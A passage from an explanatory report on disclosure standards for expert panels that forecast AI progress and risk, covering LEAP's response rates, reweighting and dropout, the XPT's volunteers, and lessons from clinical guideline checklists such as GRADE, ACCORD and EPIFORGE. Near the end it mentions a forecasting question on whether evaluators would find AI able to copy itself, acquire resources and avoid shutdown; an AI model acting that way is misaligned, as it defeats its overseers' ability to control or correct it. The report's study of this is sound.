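The two totals differ by 59, though both count people who completed at least one survey. The third column groups people by how LEAP found them and the last by their current job, but regrouping the same people wouldn't change the total. The most likely explanation is referrals. Invited experts could recommend others, which produced 172 more invitees, and the frame counts probably leave them out. If so, 339 of 4,185 invitees took part, or 8%. LEAP could have explained the difference in one sentence.

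### The nine in ten who didn't take part

A survey has nonresponse bias if the people who ignore the invitation would have answered differently, on average, from those who accept it. The bias equals the share who didn't respond multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose the 7% who took part expect AI to assist with 18% of work hours on average, and the other 93% would have said 12%. The average for everyone invited is then 0.07 × 18 + 0.93 × 12 = 12.4%, so the survey's figure is 5.6 points too high. Sending ten times as many invitations would not reduce this bias if the response rate stayed the same.

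With a 7% response rate, we can conclude very little about the whole sampling frame without making assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Three quarters of LEAP's experts gave at least a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Without such assumptions, the share of the sampling frame holding that view could be anywhere from 5% to 98%.

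Nobody needs to be that pessimistic if the publisher can show that respondents resemble the people it approached. LEAP's team made the comparison, and these are some of the results from the first survey:

| Trait | Target, from the initial frame | Respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
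| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and many of its members work on preventing an AI catastrophe. The team defined a tie broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or whose employer has ever had funding ties to the movement, so 28% is an upper bound. A tie that is a financial interest belongs in the sheet's separate field for interests. The shortage of lab employees could matter as much, since they often see models before the public does.

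The team corrected for eight traits with raking, a method that opinion pollsters use routinely and that adjusts one trait at a time. To bring Effective Altruists from 28% down to 14%, it gives each of them a weight of 14/28 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 86/72 ≈ 1.19. To bring lab employees from 8% up to 18%, it multiplies their weights by 2.25 and everyone else's by 0.89. This second step changes the share of Effective Altruists again, so the procedure repeats for all the traits until the weights settle.

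Over the first three surveys, reweighting left the typical expert median unchanged and never moved a median by more than 0.38 standard deviations. A shift of that size can still matter. If the forecasts on a question had a standard deviation of 20 points, the shift would be 7.6 points, so a publisher should give weighted and unweighted medians side by side wherever they differ.

If halving the weight of Effective Altruists and doubling that of lab employees hardly changes the medians, the forecasts can't depend much on either affiliation. But the surveys were about capabilities, science and adoption, so the result may not apply to forecasts of the chance of human extinction, where one would expect affiliation to matter more.

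Raking also corrects only for measured traits. It uses the 57 industry employees who took part to represent the 1,583 who didn't. Engineers who declined because forecasting AI seemed a waste of time have no counterparts on the panel, so weighting can't represent them.

A publisher should explain how it weighted the panel and how the weights affect the results. Policy researchers were 16% of the people invited to LEAP and 34% of those who took part, and LEAP counts them as 25% because it gives each profession an equal say. That is a sensible choice, but weights that matched the invited group would produce a slightly different "median expert". Uneven weights also reduce precision, and adjusting for lab employees alone would leave 339 people with the precision of about 298 equally weighted ones. LEAP's tests of whether groups differ use unweighted answers, so its tests and medians reflect different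 mixes of experts.

### Volunteers in the XPT

The XPT's organizers had no such list. They contacted organizations that work on existential risk, university departments and company research labs, and they advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts screened them by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The organizers chose 80 people: 32 experts on AI, 15 generalists on long-run risks, 12 experts on biological risks, 12 on nuclear war and 9 on climate.

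An open call has no response rate, and nobody can compare the panel with the population it is meant to represent. The organizers did report that about 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

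The AI experts and the superforecasters came from different social circles, which matters for interpreting the eightfold gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Readers usually see that gap only as a disagreement between people who know AI and people who forecast well. People who work on existential risk may rate it highly because they have studied it, or they may have chosen the work because they already rated it highly. The attendance figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the organizers could show how much the experts' social ties might matter by publishing separate medians for experts who had been to a meetup and those who hadn't.

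The XPT's 42% and LEAP's 28% measure different things, so LEAP's lower figure doesn't by itself show that its panel is more independent. An AI safety researcher who has never been to a meetup counts toward LEAP's figure but not the XPT's, while a curious student who went once might count only toward the XPT's. A publisher who reports an affiliation should include its definition.

Reports can misstate even the number of people in each group on a panel. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, when there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

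Sometimes personal contacts are the only practical way to recruit. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems capable of subjective experience, recruited 67 people through research groups, academic networks, policy organizations and professional contacts, and by writing to authors in the field. Very few people specialize in this subject, so the number worth publishing is an estimate of how many do. The 18 digital minds researchers who took part could be most of the field or one small group within it, and a response rate calculated from the researchers' own contacts wouldn't show which.

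### Referrals and dropouts

Referrals tend to bring in people who think alike, because people mostly know their own circle. LEAP's team asked each respondent to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This is a clever and easy precaution, but the people a respondent disagrees with may still belong to the same professional circle. Screening removed only 7 of the referred people who enrolled, so it had little effect. The remedy is to publish the number of referred panelists and the median forecast without them.

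Dropout matters most when a publisher reports that opinion has changed. If five panelists answer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, their median is 30%. If the two with the lowest answers then leave, the next survey's median is 40% even though nobody has changed their mind.

In LEAP, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The later drop was 1.7% for economists and 7.2% for policy researchers. For its eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute handled this properly by comparing the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both that wave and the first, about two thirds of the 399 who had completed any of the first three. The matched comparison shows real changes of mind among those who stayed, but not what the others would have said.

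About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out of the XPT. A four-month tournament is a bigger commitment for a busy academic than for a hobbyist, so the experts who stayed to the end are an unusual subset of an already unusual group. The superforecasters' 0.38% median covers 88 of the 89, so it apparently includes people who dropped out. A publisher should state whether a median includes the last answers of people who dropped out, and what it is without them.

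### Groups within the panel

A large panel can contain groups too small to summarize with a median. The digital minds survey had 7 professional forecasters, so their median is the middle person's answer. For groups of fewer than about ten, printing every answer anonymously would be more honest than printing a median. The survey's published breakdown (18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics) also adds up to 63, four short of the total.

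Comparisons of larger groups can mislead in the other direction, when a publisher reports that the groups agree. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four professions were small and rarely statistically significant, but the groups have between 68 and 119 members. If half of the 68 economists and half of the 76 computer scientists hold a view, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares is about 16 points, so a real 10-point gap would usually not be statistically significant. A report of "no difference" is fair only if it also gives the smallest difference the survey could have detected.

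### Whether the panelists answered independently

Nobody can tell from the answers alone how correlated the panelists' errors are, because a shared mistake shifts every answer together and leaves the spread unchanged. But a publisher can disclose how much opportunity the panelists had to influence one another.

In some methods, such as the XPT's team stages, panelists influence each other by design. In the Delphi method, experts revise their answers over several anonymous rounds of feedback, and Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI. Discussion can make a panel better informed, but it can also pull everyone toward the most persuasive member, which reduces the panel's effective size without changing its headcount. Publishing the median from both before and after the discussion takes little extra work and lets readers see how far the panel moved.

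LEAP's panelists answer separately, but they can compare their forecasts with everyone else's once FRI reports the results. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a repeated panel may help distinguish real updating from noise. It may, but panelists have had a chance to see the group's previous answer by the time a question is repeated.

The eighth wave of FRI's panel repeated a question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Nine months of AI progress could explain the change, and so could superforecasters moving toward the experts' published view. FRI could test these explanations by also asking a small new sample the same question.

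Panel size is even less informative when the panelists are AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities, for which a group of leading AI models makes new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits its main sources with its answer. This makes the forecasts more independent than if every model received the same briefing, although the models have still learned from much of the same text. Readers who can see the sources can check how much they overlap.

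When the panelists are AI models, the publisher should name each model and version, and count several runs of one model as one panelist. For instance, each of Metaculus's in-house bots forecasts a question five times and submits the combined answer as a single entry. The publisher should also count a new model version as a new panelist, because otherwise readers could mistake a change in the software for a change in the risk.

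### The panel fields on the disclosure sheet

Most of what a reader needs about the panel fits in nine entries:

1. **Target group:** whose opinion the panel is meant to represent, and how the organizers listed those people.
2. **Numbers:** how many people the organizers approached, how many took part and how many answered this particular question. After an open call, the entry should read "no response rate".
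3. **Routes:** how many panelists came by direct invitation, referral, advertisement and personal contact.
4. **Groups:** the size of each group whose forecast appears separately, and how the organizers assigned people to it.
5. **Respondents against invitees:** experience, employer and any affiliation likely to matter, with definitions.
6. **Weights:** the traits and targets, with the weighted and unweighted medians.
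7. **Dropout:** losses in each round and group, whether the answers of people who left still count, and results for those who stayed throughout.
8. **Independence:** what shared material panelists saw, whether they saw one another's answers, and the median from before any discussion.
9. **Effective size:** once enough questions have resolved, members' average squared error divided by that of the combined forecast.

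A press release without room for all nine entries can summarize them in a sentence. For LEAP's first report, it could have read: "Median of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, about 8% of those approached; 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, and reweighting for this and seven other traits made little difference."

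## What clinical guidelines disclose about panels, interests and evidence

Medicine has published the judgments of expert panels for decades, and some bad experiences have shown what readers need to know about them. A clinical practice guideline gives recommendations for preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. A medical society or health agency appoints a panel, most often of 10 to 20 people from three to five disciplines, and settles the questions the guideline will answer. Researchers collect and summarize the relevant studies in a systematic review. The panel decides how far to trust the evidence, weighs benefits against harms and agrees on the wording, and outside experts comment on a draft. A busy doctor may see only the final recommendation, such as "use this drug first".

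That line depends partly on who sat on the panel. Clinicians who perform a procedure tend to think it appropriate in more situations than clinicians who don't, and mixed panels generally make more cautious recommendations than single-discipline panels, as the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, reported in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The report also described a dispute over a guideline for severe sepsis. The guideline's main funder, Eli Lilly, was marketing a sepsis drug, and many panelists had ties to the company. Lilly and the panel maintained that the recommendations rested on high-quality trials. Critics said the panel had undervalued studies of standard treatments and had not dealt with the drug's side effects. A doctor who read only the recommendation couldn't have known about the dispute.

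### Declaring interests

The report set eight standards for trustworthy guidelines. On conflicts of interest, the Institute of Medicine wanted more than disclosure:

- Candidates declare their interests in writing before anyone appoints them, including planned activities and intellectual and institutional ties as well as money.
- Each member explains to the panel how a conflict could affect particular recommendations.
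- Members sell investments, their own and their families', in companies that the guideline could affect.
- Members with conflicts are a minority, and the chair has none.
- Funders play no part in developing the guideline.

An intellectual conflict is academic work that could leave someone attached to a point of view, such as writing the main paper in favor of a treatment.

The standards were a response to poor disclosure. Among 431 guidelines from specialty societies, 67% gave no information about the professionals on the panel. A later study of more than 200 guidelines in a US national database found that over half didn't mention sponsors or the authors' financial conflicts. Asking guideline developers whether their interests had swayed them wouldn't have helped much, because in one survey that the institute cited, only 7% thought their own industry ties had affected their recommendations,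 while nearly 20% thought their coauthors' recommendations were subject to industry influence.

The written declaration carries over to AI forecasts almost unchanged. Forecasters would declare shares or options in AI companies, employment at one, grants for work on AI risk, and well-known public predictions they would be embarrassed to abandon. Explaining how each interest could matter is at least as important as listing it, because the same interest can push different forecasts in different directions, and a reader can infer very little about this from "works in AI". An employee with stock options gains if investors expect rapid progress and regulators expect little harm. A researcher living on AI safety grants gains if funders expect a lot of harm.

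Excluding people is harder to justify. A ban on anyone with a stake in AI would remove many of the people who see new models before the public does. A minority with conflicts of interest can also shift a median only a limited amount when the panelists answer separately. Suppose 27 of 339 panelists, about 8%, work for AI labs, and their interests lead them all to give the highest answers on the panel. The median is the 170th answer in order of size. Without those 27 it would lie halfway between the 156th and 157th, so even in this extreme case their presence moves the published figure only from about the 46th percentile of the answers to the 50th. The publisher can print both medians so that readers can see the difference.

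The limits on conflicted members and chairs make more sense when panelists talk to one another, as guideline panels do and the XPT's teams did. Companies' timelines for their own models under the EU's Code of Practice would fail the institute's standards, because the company pays for the forecast, makes it and has a stake in the result.

The institute also wanted balanced panels that include experts in research methods, clinicians from several fields, and members of the groups the guideline will affect, including at least one current or former patient. For AI forecasts, superforecasters could play the role of the methods experts. Members of the public have a good claim to help choose the questions, but there is less reason to expect them to improve the answers, since they were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress.

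### Reporting how a panel reached agreement

Several checklists cover what a clinical guideline should report. AGREE II, which readers use to appraise finished guidelines, has 23 items, including one on the funder's influence and one on the panel's competing interests. RIGHT, a 2017 checklist for guideline writers, has 22 items, including one on funding and one on how the organizers handled declared interests. Both are broad, and AGREE II has only one item on how the panel reached its recommendations.

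Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, set out to fill that gap with 35 items for any method that seeks agreement among experts, including Delphi surveys. They were responding to common faults in published studies, such as not explaining how the organizers chose the panel, not giving response rates for each round, and not defining "consensus". These are some of the things ACCORD's users should report:

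- the criteria for choosing panelists, the reason for the panel's size, and who did the choosing;
- how many invitations went out, and whether panelists could suggest others;
- what evidence the organizers summarized for the panel;
- what feedback panelists received between rounds, and whether it was anonymous;
- how many people answered in each round, and what sort of people they were;
- the definition of consensus, with a reason for it;
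- any question that the organizers changed or dropped along the way, and why.

The team used a Delphi survey to build ACCORD, and the results show why the details matter. It invited 133 people, of whom 72 agreed to take part and 58, 54 and 51 completed the three rounds. The last round therefore included 38% of the people invited, but 71% of those who agreed. An item reached consensus if at least 80% of respondents supported it in two rounds. One item, on describing the role of patients and the public, failed with 87.5%, 73.1% and 76.0% support. It would have passed every time with a threshold of 70%. The steering committee then voted 11 to 0 to put it back in. That may well have been the right decision, and readers can judge it because the team reported the votes and the reversal.

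Nearly all of this applies to a forecasting panel, although Gattrell and colleagues designed ACCORD for health research and did not intend it for fields such as economics. The exception is the definition of consensus. A guideline panel has to issue one recommendation, so its members need a rule for when they agree enough. Forecasters don't need to agree, and pressing them to do so may throw away information. The 3% from the XPT's AI experts is the median of 29 answers, and nobody on the panel had to endorse it, so it would be false to say that the experts reached a consensus of 3%. In place of a definition of consensus, a forecast would report the rule that turned the answers into one number. The Institute of Medicine's standard that panels describe and explain their differences of opinion is a better model here than a consensus threshold.

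### Rating the evidence with GRADE

Readers also need to know how good the panel's evidence was. The most widely used rating system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which 53% of guideline organizations use, according to Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *The Semmelweis Framework*. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, describe the procedure:

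1. The panel writes the question and lists the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or stroke.
2. Reviewers combine the relevant studies into an estimate of the treatment's effect on each outcome.
3. They give the evidence for each outcome a starting level, which is high for randomized trials and low for other studies.
4. They lower the level by one or two steps for each serious weakness, and sometimes raise it.
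5. The panel considers all the outcomes together and decides whether to recommend the treatment, and how strongly.

The four levels describe how far the truth may lie from the estimate:

- **High:** the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** it may be substantially different.
- **Very low:** it is likely to be substantially different.

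Raters using GRADE can lower the certainty level of a body of evidence for five reasons. Most of these have a plausible counterpart in AI forecasting, though GRADE wasn't designed for forecasts.

| Reason to lower the level | Example in medicine | Possible counterpart in an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The staff who judged patients' recovery knew who had received the treatment | Many panelists have a stake in the answer |
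| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | AI experts give 3% and superforecasters 0.38% |
| Indirectness | Panel uses trials on seasonal flu to advise on bird flu (two levels lower) | Panel uses coding benchmarks to forecast effects on the whole economy |
| Imprecision | Few patients, so a wide range of possible effects | Five people answered |
| Publication bias | The evidence is a set of small studies funded by industry | Only the striking forecasts reach print |

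Raters can raise the level when the effect is very large, when bigger doses produce bigger effects, or when the likely distortions would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a simplified version of the system, keeps the same starting levels and allows raising them only for well-conducted studies. An AI forecast seems unlikely to qualify for a higher level.

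The starting levels for evidence don't transfer to forecasts. Schünemann and colleagues prefer randomized trials for judging treatments, but explicitly not for working out a patient's prognosis. A forecast is much more like a prognosis, and no randomized trial can show what will happen in 2040.

Two features of the system do transfer well. First, raters assess each outcome separately, even when the evidence comes from the same study. In trials where everyone knows who got which treatment, a doctor's judgment of whether a patient has had a stroke is open to bias, but a count of deaths is much less so. A publisher should likewise rate each forecast and not the panel as a whole, because the same LEAP experts can have a good basis for forecasting next year's FrontierMath score and almost none for forecasting the chance of a catastrophe by 2100.

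Whether evidence is precise enough depends on the decision. In the handbook's example, a treatment prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and safe, doctors might want to use it for any benefit above 0.5%, and the evidence is precise enough because the whole range is above that threshold. If a more toxic drug with the same results would need a benefit of at least 1%, the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, and raters would lower their rating of the evidence. The same applies to the disagreement between the XPT's two groups. A government that would pay for a precaution if the chance of extinction were above 0.1% can go ahead on either group's median, but a government with a threshold of 1% has to decide which group to believe.

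### Why the strength of a recommendation has its own rating

A panel's certainty about a treatment's effect is a separate judgment from the strength of its recommendation, though older grading systems often combined the two. According to *Core GRADE 7* (2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. For example, several trials have shown that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy prolongs life for some patients with inoperable lung cancer. The evidence is high-certainty, but the gain is a few months and the treatment is grueling, so a panel may reasonably make only a conditional recommendation. Strong recommendations based on poor evidence are supposed to be unusual, but according to Nagavci and colleagues, they make up as many as half of all strong recommendations in guidelines that use GRADE.

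An AI forecast involves one more judgment than a clinical guideline. Readers have to distinguish how likely the event is, how well founded that probability is (which intelligence agencies also report separately), and what anyone should do about it. A poorly founded 1% chance of disaster can justify a cheap precaution, while a well-founded 60% chance that AI will pass some benchmark may justify no action. A publisher who adds policy advice to a forecast should therefore give the reasons for the advice, including its assumptions about costs and about whose interests count.

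### When the evidence is mostly judgment

The GRADE handbook states that expert opinion "is not a category of quality of evidence", because an opinion is an interpretation of evidence, and raters should assess the evidence itself.

*Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, by Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman, treats a surgeon's report that none of 100 patients operated on for prostate cancer died of it as evidence, though weak, and the claim that "prostatectomy is effective" as opinion. For a guideline on a rare and often fatal clotting disorder, organizers used a structured form to ask specialists how many patients they had seen and how large the effects of various treatments seemed to be. They pooled the answers, rated them as very low certainty, and gave them to the panel alongside the published research. The specialists still had to use some judgment to estimate the effects, but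 the form recorded their experience so that others could examine it.

AI forecasters could do the same with little effort. Lab employees and heavy users have seen things that others haven't, and a form could ask about them. For example, it could ask how many tasks of a given length they gave an AI agent last month, how many it finished unaided, and what went wrong with the rest. Their answers would be more useful to the next forecaster than another estimate of when AI will automate software engineering. Confidentiality agreements would prevent some panelists from answering, and the publisher should report how many.

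Guideline panels rely on opinion a good deal and often don't explain it. Of the organizations that use GRADE, 42% still fall back on expert opinion when evidence is scarce. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (2024) examined 66 guidelines and found that 32 used expert opinion or allowed it. Half of those 32 gave it the same grade as weak studies, so readers couldn't tell which of the two a recommendation was based on. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (2017) counted 907 recommendations labeled as expert opinion, and for 91% of them the panel gave no reason for the label.

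Nagavci and colleagues want panels to replace that label with four classes, based on whether a recommendation rests on direct comparisons of treatments, indirect comparisons, studies without a comparison group, or judgment alone. Panels would "recommend" or "suggest" when they have comparative evidence, but when they have only judgment, they would write only "consider", followed by "based on expert judgment". The team refined the scheme on 30 published recommendations and hasn't yet measured how often different raters assign the same class.

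A simpler version would suit AI forecasts:

- **Direct:** the forecast extends past values of the quantity it is about, such as the length of software task that models can complete.
- **Indirect:** it infers the quantity from something related, such as hours of work saved from benchmark scores.
- **Judgment:** there is no series of past values to extend, as with human extinction.

GRADE is too strict about forecasts in one respect. A forecaster's opinions are scored whenever the questions resolve, while a surgeon's general opinion that an operation works rarely is. A long record of accurate forecasts is evidence that the next one deserves some trust, even if the forecaster can't fully explain it. For questions due within a year or two, a publisher can therefore support pure judgment with scores. GRADE's strictness seems about right for a forecast about 2100, because no scores exist for forecasts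 made anywhere near that far ahead.

### EPIFORGE, a checklist for epidemic forecasts

The closest thing to an existing disclosure checklist for AI forecasts comes from epidemiology. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the EPIFORGE 2020 checklist. It followed a review of forecasts made during the Zika epidemic, which found that they varied in reproducibility and in how they handled uncertainty.

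A six-person steering committee drafted 20 items and invited 69 modelers and users of models to a Delphi survey, and 46 took part. In three rounds by email in late 2019, they scored each item from 1 (not important) to 10 (very important) and could propose new ones. The committee kept items with a mean score of 8 or more, dropped those below 5, and took those from 5 to 7 to a meeting in January 2020. The rule as described doesn't cover means between 7 and 8. The final list has 19 items, most of which are useful for AI forecasting.

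| EPIFORGE items | What authors should report | Use for an AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That the study is a forecast or prediction, in the title or abstract | Carries over; it separates forecasts from scenarios |
| 2 | The purpose and the exact targets | Carries over, with resolution criteria added |
| 3, 8, 9 | Methods, type of model, assumptions, and the code or a reason for withholding it | Carries over for models; a panel would publish its questionnaire and the panelists' reasons |
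| 4 | Whether the forecast was prospective, in real time or retrospective | Carries over |
| 5–7 | The source data, its origin and how the authors processed it | For a panel, the background material and the anonymous answers |
| 10–12 | Validation, the accuracy measure, and comparison with a simple benchmark | Carries over once similar questions have resolved |
| 13 | The horizon, with a reason for its length | Carries over |
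| 14, 15 | Uncertainty, and a summary in plain language | Carries over |
| 16 | A time-stamped version number for published results | Carries over, and should be compulsory |
| 17 | Weaknesses | Carries over |
| 18, 19 | Implications for a particular epidemic, and whether results apply to other populations | Mostly doesn't carry over |

The fourth item matters because a forecast about the past is easy to get right. A modeler who fits a model to last winter's flu season and then "forecasts" that season has already seen the answer. The risk is greater when AI models do the forecasting, since a model trained on news from 2025 may reproduce what happened instead of predicting it. The publisher has to give both the date of the forecast and the date when the model's training data ends.

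Pollett and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark, such as a seasonal average or a model that predicts this week's cases from last week's. They accept that a new disease may not have one. AI forecasters lack a benchmark less often than they might think, since many of their targets have at least a year or two of past values.

Authors should justify the forecast horizon because accuracy usually declines with distance, and a single average score can hide this. Epidemic modelers can show how much less accurate their forecasts are at four weeks than at one. The XPT's organizers had no comparable data reaching to 2100, so an accurate disclosure would say that nobody knows how fast accuracy declines over 78 years.

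As Pollett and colleagues explain, a time stamp proves that a forecast came before the event and shows readers when it changed. They only "encourage" one, which is too weak for AI forecasts. FRI corrected its account of the 23% forecast within about three weeks of publication, so two people could accurately quote different sentences from the same report. A version number on each would show which text they were quoting. The Institute of Medicine's standards add a date that EPIFORGE lacks. They say guidelines should state when the panel reviewed the evidence and when it plans to do so again. For AI forecasts, the planned review date would work as an expiry date.

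The main gap in EPIFORGE, which was written with computer models in mind, is that none of its 19 items covers who made the forecast, who paid for it or what interests they had. ACCORD covers all of those but has no item on accuracy, because a consensus is not later checked against an outcome. AI forecasts come from panels and make claims that will be tested against events, so they need both sets of items. Neither checklist has an item on who decides what happened, presumably because health agencies count flu cases whether or not anyone has forecast them. AI forecasts need such an item, because no agency determines whether a claim like "AI matches the best human minds" has come true.

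### Whether authors follow checklists

Journals that require a completed checklist seem to get better-reported papers. Pollett and colleagues report "demonstrable improvements" in how researchers describe their studies, citing among other work a comparison of clinical trial reports from 2000 and 2006. This is decent evidence that reporting improved but weaker evidence that checklists were the cause, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from other changes in those years.

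Adherence to standards is less consistent when nobody enforces them. When researchers first compared guidelines with the 2011 standards, fewer than half of the guidelines met most of the standards, although panels had had little time to adopt them. The EQUATOR Network's library lists more than 440 reporting checklists for health research, and Gattrell and colleagues note that only 15.7% of them mention any plan for getting people to use them.

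Readers can also apply a checklist themselves. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates* (2023), which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, turned EPIFORGE into nine criteria worth up to two points each. Papers with more than 15 of the 18 points earned a "very high" rating for reporting, so a paper could score zero on one criterion and still get that rating. Under the same scoring, an AI forecast with a well-documented panel but no resolution criteria could also be rated "very high". It would be better to leave the fields unscored and have the publisher write "not reported" in any that are empty.

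Most AI forecasts appear in reports, dashboards and forum posts, where no journal editor can send them back for revision. But funders of forecasting projects and officials who quote the results could refuse forecasts that have no disclosure sheet.

Even a full sheet doesn't guarantee a correct summary, but it lets outside readers catch the mistake, as they did with LEAP's 23%.

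## Reporting hours, materials and incentives

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of LEAP's first three surveys, compared with 90 minutes for the median superforecaster and 29 for the median member of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, so a typical expert spent seven to nine minutes per question, often making forecasts for several dates and giving a range for each.

That is long for a survey but short for a forecast. The Pew Research Center, for example, aims for 10 to 15 minutes in total on its American Trends Panel. In a 2023 project on AI risk, FRI used the term "flash" forecast for any forecast people were meant to make in about ten minutes, and allowed about an hour for the questions it cared about most. By that standard, the LEAP experts' answers are flash forecasts.

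LEAP's timer records active time in the survey window and pauses when a respondent leaves the page, even to look something up, so Murphy and colleagues treat the median times as a likely lower bound. The timer misses the most time for people who do the most outside research, so the gap between superforecasters and experts may well be wider than 46 minutes. Asking respondents at the end of the survey how long they spent on it elsewhere would help.

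The team also used the times to remove careless respondents. It dropped anyone who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per explanation. The rule required both because some panelists finish early after skipping questions on which they have inside information. It removed 2 experts and 35 members of the public. A publisher should also report how many people skipped each question for this reason, since they may be the best-informed panelists.

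### Whether more time makes a forecast better

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analyzed 743 of its volunteers, who chose among 199 questions over two years. A typical question was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012.

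People who spent longer on a question before answering were more accurate, as were people who updated their forecasts more often. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks the correlates of accuracy, with past performance first, frequent forecasts on the same question second, deliberation time third and domain expertise sixth. Scores on a political knowledge test had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy, the same as scores on reasoning tests.

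Frequent updaters have an advantage partly because their later forecasts can draw on more news. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the researchers averaged the scores of all the forecasts a person made on a question, so someone who updated a week before the deadline had an edge over someone who answered once in the first week. LEAP takes one answer per survey and plans to repeat its recurring questions once a year, so its panelists have little chance to benefit in this way. For a one-off survey, the date of the answers is more useful to a reader than any measure of updating.

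The link between time and accuracy may not be entirely causal, because the researchers randomly assigned training and teamwork but let people decide how long to think. People who spent longer on a test of abstract visual puzzles also tended to be better forecasters (a correlation of 0.12). The puzzles can't have taught them anything about topics such as Syria, so part of the link is probably that careful people take their time over everything. People may also have spent longer on questions they already knew something about.

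Experiments that compare people with themselves avoid confounding by differences in personality. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) asked participants to estimate unknown quantities, first by gut feeling and then after deliberation. The second answers were significantly better. This is decent causal evidence that some deliberation is better than none, although the participants were estimating quantities, not forecasting events. It doesn't show that people who have already spent many hours on a question benefit from spending more.

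There is better causal evidence that how forecasters use their time affects accuracy. In an earlier paper on the tournament, Mellers et al. reported that randomly assigned training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasters more accurate, as did working in teams. The training took about an hour and covered habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Its effect lasted at least a year. A publisher who reports hours should therefore also report whether panelists had any training.

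All of this evidence concerns political events at most a few years ahead, and AI Impacts warns that it may not generalize to technology or to longer horizons. The little evidence on AI doesn't suggest that forecasters who spend more time are more accurate. Superforecasters spent twice as long as experts on LEAP's surveys, but in Todd's scoring of AI forecasts, superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than experts had.

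### Eighty hours on AI risk

After the XPT, some readers suspected that superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a low probability because they hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was enough. FRI tested this idea in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

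*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes its 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected them to give more than 10%. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

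The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into flash questions and four into questions meant to take an hour each.

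| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk estimate, start and end | 0.10%, then 0.12% | 25%, then 20% |
| Mean risk estimate, start and end | 0.54%, then 0.46% | 28.4%, then 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Changes of mind | 5 up, 4 down, 1 corrected a typo | 6 down, none up |

The groups barely converged. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The skeptics' mean fell, away from the concerned group's estimates. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which happened outside the project and was not an argument the skeptics had made.

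The best crux was whether an organization such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The hours did help locate the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. They also gave similar odds that AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. They differed over timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

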